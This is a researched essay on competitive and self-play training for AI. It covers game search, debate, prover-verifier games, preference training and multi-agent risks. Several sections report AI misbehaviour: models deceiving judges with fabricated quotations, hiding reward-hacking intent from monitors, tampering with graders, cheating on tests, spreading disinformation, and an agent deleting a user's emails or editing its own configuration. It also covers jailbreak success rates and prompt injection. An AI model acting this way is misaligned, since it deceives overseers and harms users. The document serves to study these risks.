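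An opponent that learns is harder to do without. A single fixed opponent isn't enough, as rock-paper-scissors shows, and the language models that Liu and colleagues trained on simple games also stopped improving against fixed opponents. A varied collection is better. Suppose a learner faces three opponents at random, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. If it can remember earlier rounds, it will learn to identify each opponent and beat it. But a cleverer opponent could play rock a few times and then switch to scissors just as the learner moved to paper. To learn to guard against this, the learner would need to train against opponents that switch, and someone would have to think of them in advance. KataGo had the same problem when it trained on attack positions that people had written down. It could defend against the attack those positions came from but not against new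 ones.

The best evidence that a program doesn't need an opponent in training comes from Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program that plays by searching from the rules. On each turn, it keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, often hundreds of thousands of them, and picks a few hundred at random. It then builds a tree of possible continuations and calculates an approximate equilibrium for both players, extending the tree and recalculating until it runs out of time.

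Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player. Zhang and Sandholm did not train it against anyone, so superhuman play in this game didn't require an opponent in training.

This is limited evidence, because Obscuro judged positions with a neural network already trained for Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced this network with a simple formula that counted pieces and visible squares, the weakened program scored only 18 per cent against the full one. It still scored 55 per cent against the previous best program, so the search itself accounts for a good part of Obscuro's strength.

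Obscuro's search also contains an opponent that adapts. Every time Obscuro improves its own plan, it recalculates how the other player should respond. This simulated player exists for only a few seconds, but it serves the same purpose as a rival in self-play. A program that knows the rules can therefore move the competition from training into planning, but can't eliminate it. The program also needs to know the rules exactly, including who can see what, which is rarely possible in a business negotiation.

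Human opponents also adapt, and no one has to simulate them, but it is hard to get enough games. Straka and colleagues counted 173,776 ranked games on the Generals.io ladder in two months. A learner that took part in every game on a ladder that busy would take about 156 years to play 163 million games, the number Ataraxos needed in Stratego. People are more useful for testing a finished agent, or for showing an agent how people behave, as they did in Diplomacy.

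In strategic domains, then, something has to respond to the agent's strategy and look for its weaknesses. This is the best-supported part of the competition claim. But a learning rival, a calculation or a human can fill that role, and Obscuro shows that it doesn't always have to be filled during training.

### How much useful work is strategic?

Brown and Sandholm mention auctions, cybersecurity and pricing as uses of equilibrium ideas, and Zhang and Sandholm add negotiation, business, finance and defence. According to Technology Networks' *“Superhuman” AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*, Sandholm founded one company to apply such methods to poker, gaming, business and medicine, and another for defence and intelligence.

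Strategic work is less common than these lists suggest, because most jobs in such fields are only partly strategic. A firm bidding at an auction has to guess what its rivals will bid, but it also has to estimate what the item is worth, which may not depend on the rivals' plans. A small investor can treat share prices as given, but a large fund has to consider that other traders may notice its orders and trade ahead of them.

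Security comes closest to a pure contest. Attackers study the defence in use and look for a way round it, so a defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a language model trained together with an attacker that learned to write prompts to make the model misbehave. After training, the model was tested with attack methods that adapt to their target.

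| Attack method | Original model | Earlier self-play defence | Trained with a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The figures give the share of attacks that succeeded. Training with the attacker helped a great deal against PAIR and TAP, which write prompts a person could read. It helped less against GCG, against which the earlier defence did slightly better. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement a large, fixed collection of attacks would have produced.

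*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a longer contest in which AI agents rewrote attack and defence programs for a simulated driving system and a humanoid robot over eight generations. New attacks defeated old defences, and new defences partly restored protection. By the fifth generation, the attackers had started to target the defences themselves. Some failures persisted to the end, much as they did in Go. Each robot had only one run, so the exact pattern may not repeat.

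Sometimes a fixed rule works better than training against an opponent. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email. If a developer trains a detector to recognise the attacks, *AutoDojo* searches for new ones that the detector misses. The most robust defences it found restrict where the agent can get the details of an action, rather than trying to detect malicious text. For example, an agent might be able to send money only to an account that its user has named, whatever an email says. A designer can write such a rule without training anything against an attacker.

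In negotiation, unlike in poker, both sides can gain from an agreement. An agent that practised only with copies of itself might become skilled at reaching deals with them and still misread a human customer who expects a small concession after each refusal. Like an agent that plays Diplomacy, it would need to learn from people, or at least from records of what they do.

Much other valuable work isn't strategic. A bridge has to withstand the wind, but the wind doesn't adapt to the bridge's weaknesses. Most of a bank's software has to give the right answers to customers who want it to work, while the login page and fraud checks also have to withstand people trying to break them. The bank has the most reason to train its AI against an adversary for work on those parts.

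## Can competition supply a training signal when nobody can grade the output?

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't reliably grade either one. Supporters of competition see this as a way past the limits of human data. When nobody can score an AI's work, developers could set two AIs against each other and reward the winner. This works when a set of rules or a reliable check decides who wins. When a judge decides, an AI can learn to outperform the judge at the task, but it can also learn to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

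### From wins to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn wins and losses into numbers. It gives each player a strength and assumes that a player with strength a beats one with strength b with probability

a / (a + b)

The Elo system used in chess puts the same idea on a different scale. If two players have ratings A and B, the expected score of the player with rating A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

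1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Suppose two players are rated 2000 and 1600. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a typical step size of 20, the stronger player gains about 2 points for winning and loses about 18 for losing.

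The Elo formula predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings. Players rated 1000 and 600 have the same expected scores against each other as players rated 1500 and 1100. Ratings can therefore rank players without showing whether any of them is good. If three AI models all recommend the wrong drug for a patient, a panel that likes confident writing can still rank them, and the ratings may predict the panel's next choice very well.

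Sometimes ratings can't put the players in order. KataGo beats human amateurs at Go, and amateurs beat the attacking program that Wang and colleagues trained, but that program beats KataGo. No three ratings can describe these results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

### Rules and judges

In chess or Go, nobody has to judge the moves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that a novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can let another copy of the program reply, watch the game to its end, and count the score.

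When two business plans compete, no rule determines the winner, so a person or another AI has to choose. Silver and Sutton count even choosing the best of several actions as prejudgement if the chooser hasn't seen the results. The judge's ability to recognise a better plan can then limit how far the system improves, just as human data can.

Comparing answers does remove one kind of error. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the sum of three things:

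quality + leniency + appeal

Leniency is how generous the judge is on that question. Appeal is whatever impresses the judge without making the answer better, such as a confident tone. When the judge compares two answers to the same question, leniency cancels out, which leaves

difference in quality + difference in appeal

Comparisons therefore help when judges are inconsistently generous. (GRPO gets the same benefit from absolute scores by subtracting the group's average.) But comparing two answers doesn't cancel out differences in their appeal, and a model in training will increase either appeal or quality, whichever is easier. A comparison also produces a winner when both answers are wrong, whereas a judge who marks each answer separately can reject both.

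Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of grading at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward.) They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used these only to measure progress.

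In one version, the judge compared two solutions and gave the whole reward to the one it preferred. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make the faults in a wrong one easier to see. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge graded solutions one at a time, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. This preliminary experiment used a single judge, but it is the most direct test here of relative against absolute grading.

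### Preference training as a game

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, deals with preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce these majorities. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three answers the same strength and predict an even split for each pair.

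The Nash method instead treats training as a contest between two policies. Each writes an answer, and a network trained on human comparisons predicts which one people would prefer. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. If one answer beat all the others, the policy would always give that one.

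Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPPO, is a practical method from 2024 based on the same idea. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a preference network compares them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that win often. SPPO raised the win rate of a model with 7 billion weights against GPT-4 Turbo from about 17 to about 28.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 chooses the better answer. The preference network had only 0.4 billion weights.

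In one sense the model easily surpassed its judge, because the preference network can't write answers. But the test measured which answers another AI judge preferred, not whether they were true. In both methods the preference network decides who wins, so the equilibrium is the best possible response to its predictions, including the wrong ones. The game represents disagreement among raters better than a single score does, but it doesn't add anything that none of the raters knew.

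### Models that mark their own work

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper from Meta, replaced the separate judge with the model being trained. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five, and was then trained to favour its highest-scoring answers over its lowest-scoring ones. Two rounds of this raised a Llama 2 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from about 10 to about 20 per cent. The model's scores also came to agree slightly better with human rankings.

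Training a model on its own judgments can work if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes both when writing and when judging. A model that has learned a false date will write it and then mark it correct. As with SPPO, a win rate doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate.

Language Self-Play pits a Challenger, which writes instructions, against a Solver, which answers them, but a separate reward model still scores the answers. Kuba and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. The original would win a third of the time against itself, tie a third and lose a third.

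| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| GRPO on ready-made instructions | 40.9% |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% |
| Self-play with an added quality score | 40.6% |
| GRPO, then zero-sum self-play | 40.0% |
| GRPO, then self-play with a quality score | 43.1% |

The contest was an almost perfect substitute for the ready-made instructions, but it improved on them only when used as a second stage with the quality score. That second stage helped most with open-ended conversation but made the model worse on some ordinary user requests.

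In Kuba and colleagues' experiments, competition didn't replace the reward model that scored the output. With an earlier reward model, all the methods earned more reward without doing better on AlpacaEval. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that, without verifiable rewards, the quality of the reward model's scores limits how good the Solver can become. They didn't test whether the Solver had surpassed that limit.

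### Debate

Debate is a more ambitious attempt to get past the judge's limits, because the rival helps the judge as well as challenging the learner. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge may think Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob then mentions an express service that takes two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports or hear everything that could be said about Bali. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

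Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. This judge can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If an AI proposes answers for it to check, it can solve the problems in NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to find. With a debate of polynomial length, the judge can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

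Counting prime numbers shows how a debate does this. Alice states how many primes there are in a range of about a million numbers and in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, either the count for at least one half is also wrong or the two counts don't add up to the total. Bob picks a half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge learns whether Alice's total was right by checking only some additions and whether one number is prime.

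The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is right about the last step. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, not a prediction about people and neural networks.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Real debaters have limited computing power, which causes the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that an equally capable opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the mistake.

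Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, offer a solution for some questions. Suppose Alice defends a claim by saying that two thirds of the published papers on a topic support it, and everyone agrees that a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from the two thirds she relies on, and his chance of picking one of her errors is at least

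(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is this sensitive to small errors, so she has to choose a sturdier one.

Each paper may need its own argument, which Alice breaks down in the same way. With three levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement at the bottom is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 300 times would give him a 99 per cent chance of catching Alice at least once. If each argument had 99 parts, checking every statement at the bottom would take 99³ checks, or almost a million.

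Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does, and that no set of rules can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. But some questions don't break down into robust arguments, and the proof assumes that the human's answers at the bottom of the argument are correct. If those answers are wrong, an honest debate will lead to the wrong conclusion.

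### What happens in real debates

Irving and colleagues tested debate with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was a small neural network. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent after a debate, but only 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program could switch to a different wrong digit partway through. The dishonest program couldn't lie about the pixels, though, and most real arguments rely at least partly on evidence that can be faked.

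In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debates in ordinary language in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve.

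Accuracy started below chance partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these beliefs, but people still chose the false statement more than 40 per cent of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. This matters for training because an AI would have to judge most of the debates.

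### Training on debates

In these experiments the debaters didn't learn from the judge's decisions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success in training debaters, using questions about stories. Its trained debaters helped a judge choose the right answer more often, which earlier attempts at training had failed to do.

Kenton and colleagues then tested whether debate training makes a model better at the task itself. Their model solved a mathematics problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the share against.

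| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the true one | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7 per cent of these problems itself, but the model exceeded that level with or without a rival, so the judge's ability did not limit the model's. Debate added about two points, which closed a little under half of the gap between training without a rival and training with the true answers.

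Debate made a bigger difference later in training. Without Bob, accuracy peaked and then declined as the model learned to deceive the judge. It inserted fake remarks from the judge or Bob, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did this in about nine out of ten solutions. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Without the true answers, nobody would know when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the two points.

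It isn't clear whether Bob, the critic, had to learn. In preliminary experiments, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, which suggests that he did. But Kenton and colleagues also describe another project, which used an approximation to training that took less compute, and there improving the critic added little.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer, and he soon won almost every debate. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, he rarely conceded late in training, although one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, but she started writing words in capital letters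 and accusing Bob.

Two further experiments suggest that persuasion is a persistent problem because Bob struggles to convince the judge of the right answer even when he can learn to recognize it himself. In one, the researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, and he improved only slowly. In the other, they rewarded him for assessing the solutions himself, and he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well.

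In the other experiment, they trained models on a fifth of the problems. The models' skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than their skill at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools a judge may work on almost any question, while a mathematical technique works only on some. If so, persuasion may be easier for a model to learn than the task.

### Prover-verifier games

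Prover-verifier games train the judge as well as the debaters. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. Its reward was highest when a smaller model, the verifier, gave a high score to a correct solution in the helpful role or to a wrong solution in the sneaky role. The verifier learned from pairs of correct and wrong solutions, using the Bradley-Terry formula to score the correct one higher.

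Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The contest made correct work easier to check, but it didn't make the prover better at mathematics than direct training did. The verifier judged how convincing each solution was, but the experiment relied on known answers to determine which solutions should have been convincing, so it can't show what would happen if nobody knew the answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. This method still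 needs the known answers to train the verifier, and it also gives them to the sneaky model so that it can avoid them.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained one model to write statements that a document doesn't support and another to detect them, with no such check on the contest. The writer had the same reward rule as Absolute Zero's proposer, so it earned the most for statements that the detector flagged only occasionally. It learned to win by writing true statements, because the detector rarely flagged them and the rule counted this as a failure to catch false ones.

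Yang and colleagues therefore rewarded the writer only if its statement left out the known correct answer or named something that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The writer then began to refuse to answer or to produce meaningless text, so they had to penalise that too. With these checks in place, small detectors matched or outperformed some much larger models. Competition supplied harder examples, but the researchers needed the checks to ensure that the examples were of the right kind.

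### Doing without a contest

The simplest alternative to competition is to wait and see what happens. A system that forecasts rain gets an absolute grade the next day and needs no rival. One that designs pension policy might wait 30 years for its grade, and by then wars and recessions would have affected the result as much as the policy did. A contest gives an answer immediately, but a judge has to predict the outcome.

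Formal checking is fast and doesn't depend on opinion. Kenton and colleagues' most accurate model learned from a program that compared final answers, and they say anyone who had such answers would simply use them. A proof checker can even confirm a new result, if someone has stated the problem correctly in formal terms.

People can also break a task into parts they can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions of this idea as close relatives of debate. In factored cognition, a person divides a difficult task into pieces that each take a manageable amount of time. In amplification, an AI answers a person's sub-questions, the person combines the answers, and the AI learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it can then help with harder questions.

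Irving and colleagues show that amplification, which has no rival, can in theory solve the same PSPACE problems as debate. They see one advantage for debate, since a person using amplification may not know which sub-questions to ask. In the holiday example, someone who had forgotten about passports wouldn't think to ask about them, but an opponent would have a reason to bring them up. They add that amplification could also have this advantage if another AI learned to ask questions that expose inconsistencies, but that would reintroduce a rival.

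Dividing an answer into steps doesn't seem to be enough. When Kenton and colleagues made their model write short numbered steps for the judge, its accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. They suspect that the strict format distracted the model from the mathematics. But the judge still had to assess the whole solution, so this didn't fully test checking each part separately.

### When an argument tells the judge something

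*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied what makes an argument useful rather than merely persuasive. Weaker AI judges assessed solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic's comments. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the judge did much better with a critic, gaining about 14 to 16 points on a score that combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the score hardly changed.

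The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. For example, a critic could name an input that makes a program give the wrong output, and the judge could trace the program on that input. Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Five pairs are too few to show a general rule, but the result fits the experiments with digits and mathematics.

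The critic in this study could agree with the solution, both sides could win, and neither was learning, so the critic was not really a rival. One comment from the critic gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Much of the value of debate may therefore come from an informed second opinion. Competition becomes more useful during training, when the model is learning to hide its mistakes and a critic has to keep looking for them.

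Relative grading therefore adds information when a rival can point to something the judge would have missed but can check, such as a faulty line of code, a misquoted source or a sum that doesn't add up. If two AIs propose different 20-year research programmes, the judge may be unable to check the main objections to either. The judge will still pick a winner, and after thousands of such contests both AIs will be better at winning, whether or not their programmes have improved.

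## Is competitive training more dangerous than single-agent training?

In most domains, developers seem able to build superhuman AI without competitive training, so they don't have to accept whatever harm it causes. AlphaTensor had no opponent, and the model that learned to repair bugs it had planted did almost as well when it received no reward for defeating itself. If competition were essential, developers would have to accept the risks or settle for weaker systems.

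Competition can give an AI reasons to deceive and weaken others. But an AI can also learn to cheat without a rival, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of training in models of equal ability. The evidence so far suggests that which behavior is rewarded matters more than whether another learner is present.

### How a contest can teach bad habits

Suppose two agents do similar jobs and earn scores of A and B. If the first agent's reward is A, it gains only by raising its own score, but if its reward is A − B, it gains just as much by lowering the other agent's score. In Go this is harmless, because a player can hurt the opponent only by finding good moves. Agents that share a computer, a group of customers or a message channel have other ways to lower each other's scores.

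Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, think evolution may have favoured vengefulness, dishonesty and spite in humans because people competed. They suggest that training could favour the same traits in AI if it rewards agents for outperforming others or gives them opposed goals. They call these traits dispositions, tendencies that affect how an agent pursues almost any goal. Bluffing is legitimate in poker, but a general disposition to mislead would also affect a medical report. An agent may show such a disposition only once it can deceive reliably, so a weak model's honesty is poor evidence that a stronger one will be honest.

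A contest also has no natural stopping point. Once a program passes every test in a fixed test suite, its reward can't rise. Two equally good players each win half their games however strong they become, so each can still gain from any extra advantage, fair or unfair. But some single-agent rewards, such as a company's profit, have no maximum either.

When opponents keep learning, an agent's behaviour may also keep changing, and a safety test may be out of date within months. A developer can freeze the finished model and test it again, but that doesn't help if the agent keeps learning in use or meets other agents that react to it in unexpected ways. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the 2010 flash crash, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

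Most of the dangers that Hammond and colleagues list don't depend on training against a rival. They describe three ways that groups of agents can fail:

- Miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as two firms' pricing programs might.

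They also name seven factors that make these failures more likely. Only one, selection pressures, includes the effects of training. The others are unequal information, network effects, unstable dynamics, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new security threats. Agents trained alone can face all of these when they later interact, so single-agent training doesn't remove them.

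### What can go wrong without a rival

A grounded reward captures only the results that someone thought to measure. If a test checks only that a program outputs 12, a program that always prints 12 will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, and an agent can learn it without a competitor.

The effects of reward hacking may also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking had led to broader misalignment, meaning unwanted behaviour well beyond the original cheating. The training was production reinforcement learning, the kind a company uses to build its models, and involved no competing agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites this work among several studies suggesting that reward hacking learned in training can carry over to unrelated tasks.

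A lone agent can also learn to conceal its cheating, because it can deceive a grader or monitor even without an opponent. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and catch reward hacking in coding tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained the model heavily on it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) mentions an investigation of AI agents that had put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system, though it notes that this doesn't show how they acquired the behaviour.

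Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. They want agents to pursue goals in the real world over months or years, which by default gives people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect agents to become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. Long-term goals create another problem, because an agent rewarded for a year's results loses some of that reward if someone stops it early.

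*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents in which agents went wrong while acting over long periods, neither involving a rival. Both involved OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI act on a user's behalf. In one, the agent ran short of working memory, dropped an instruction to ask before acting, and began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

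Silver and Sutton also expect learning from experience to have some safety benefits. An agent could notice that people are worried or unhappy and change what it does. People could correct a bad reward over time, for example before an agent running a factory turned all of the Earth's resources into paperclips. Learning from the physical world also takes time, since even an AI can't finish a drug trial overnight.

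The limit on speed applies only when an agent learns in the physical world. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in days, and an agent working alone in software could learn just as fast. Correcting the reward works only if people notice the problem in time. If an agent gets more reward when users show less concern, it could learn to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

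Hughes and colleagues have similar worries about open-ended systems, with or without rivals. An agent may satisfy its goal as written but not as intended, or learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training. People may also struggle to steer a system whose purpose is to surprise them. Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should build only systems that people can understand and guide. Their definition offers one safeguard in theory, because a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't understand its inventions. But the definition doesn't prevent a developer from running such a system.

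Sheth and colleagues build on this definition to explain why a safety check can expire. Let h(A) be the harm that a future product A would do, and let Mₜ be what an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

and the observer accepts the product if the estimate is no higher than some limit ε. A system can produce something below the limit at one time and something above it later. If a laboratory's AI designs ten safe molecules, an inspector who approves them all hasn't learned that the thousandth will be safe. This applies to a lone inventor as much as to competing ones, so shifting behaviour isn't a danger of contests alone.

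### Models that compete for customers, voters and attention

The best-known evidence against competition comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. The models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, had about 8 billion weights each. They wrote sales pitches for Amazon electronics, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and posts about news articles.

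El and Zou had a model write two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the more popular message. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. Each setting used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

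After text-feedback training, the models' messages beat those of the untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
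| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten measures got worse, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its sales pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

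The percentages in the paper's summary often make the effect look larger than it was. The "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or from about 23 pitches to 27 if each test product had one pitch. That could easily be chance. Qwen's rise in social-media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama's social-media disinformation fell by more than a quarter with the same training.

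The summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation for Qwen. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent, so combining the two models' results doesn't exaggerate the trade-off.

It is less clear that competition caused the harm. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading product claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent, while its sales hardly changed. Perhaps any further training on its own pitches would have led to more misleading claims. El and Zou could have tested this by training another copy on pitches picked at random, but their main results don't include that comparison.

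The models also had no rival of the kind the competition claim is about, because both messages came from the same model, neither affected the other, and the simulated audience never learned. The messages were graded against each other by a judge that couldn't check every claim. A lone seller rewarded for each sale would have much the same reason to invent a silicone case. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding persuasion than against training with opponents.

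*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies something closer to a contest between learners. Its agents bid against one another and revised their strategies by reflecting on earlier rounds. Without constraints on how they changed, they reliably drifted towards deception, even though honest strategies could still work. They also justified or denied their deception.

However, rewarding models only for winning may not teach them manipulation well. In hidden-role games, players must work out who is secretly on the other side and persuade others how to vote. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewarding only wins and losses didn't reliably teach models these skills. The models improved when they were also rewarded for reading and influencing other players, and human evaluators then found them more persuasive. This training took place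 among players on the same side, so a model can become better at influencing people by practising with allies.

### Cheating among teammates

Vaid's experiments show that agents can also spread bad behaviour while working together. The agents were teammates and their weights never changed, so the experiments are not evidence about competition, although they are sometimes read that way. Vaid registered the predictions in advance and ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round as one agent. Most of the agents used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

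Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

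Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33 per cent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. The cause was a sentence telling the teams that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The first-round cheating therefore came from knowing how the grader worked, which is also a risk in single-agent training.

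Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. Among agents who were warned, 82 per cent cheated when the cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

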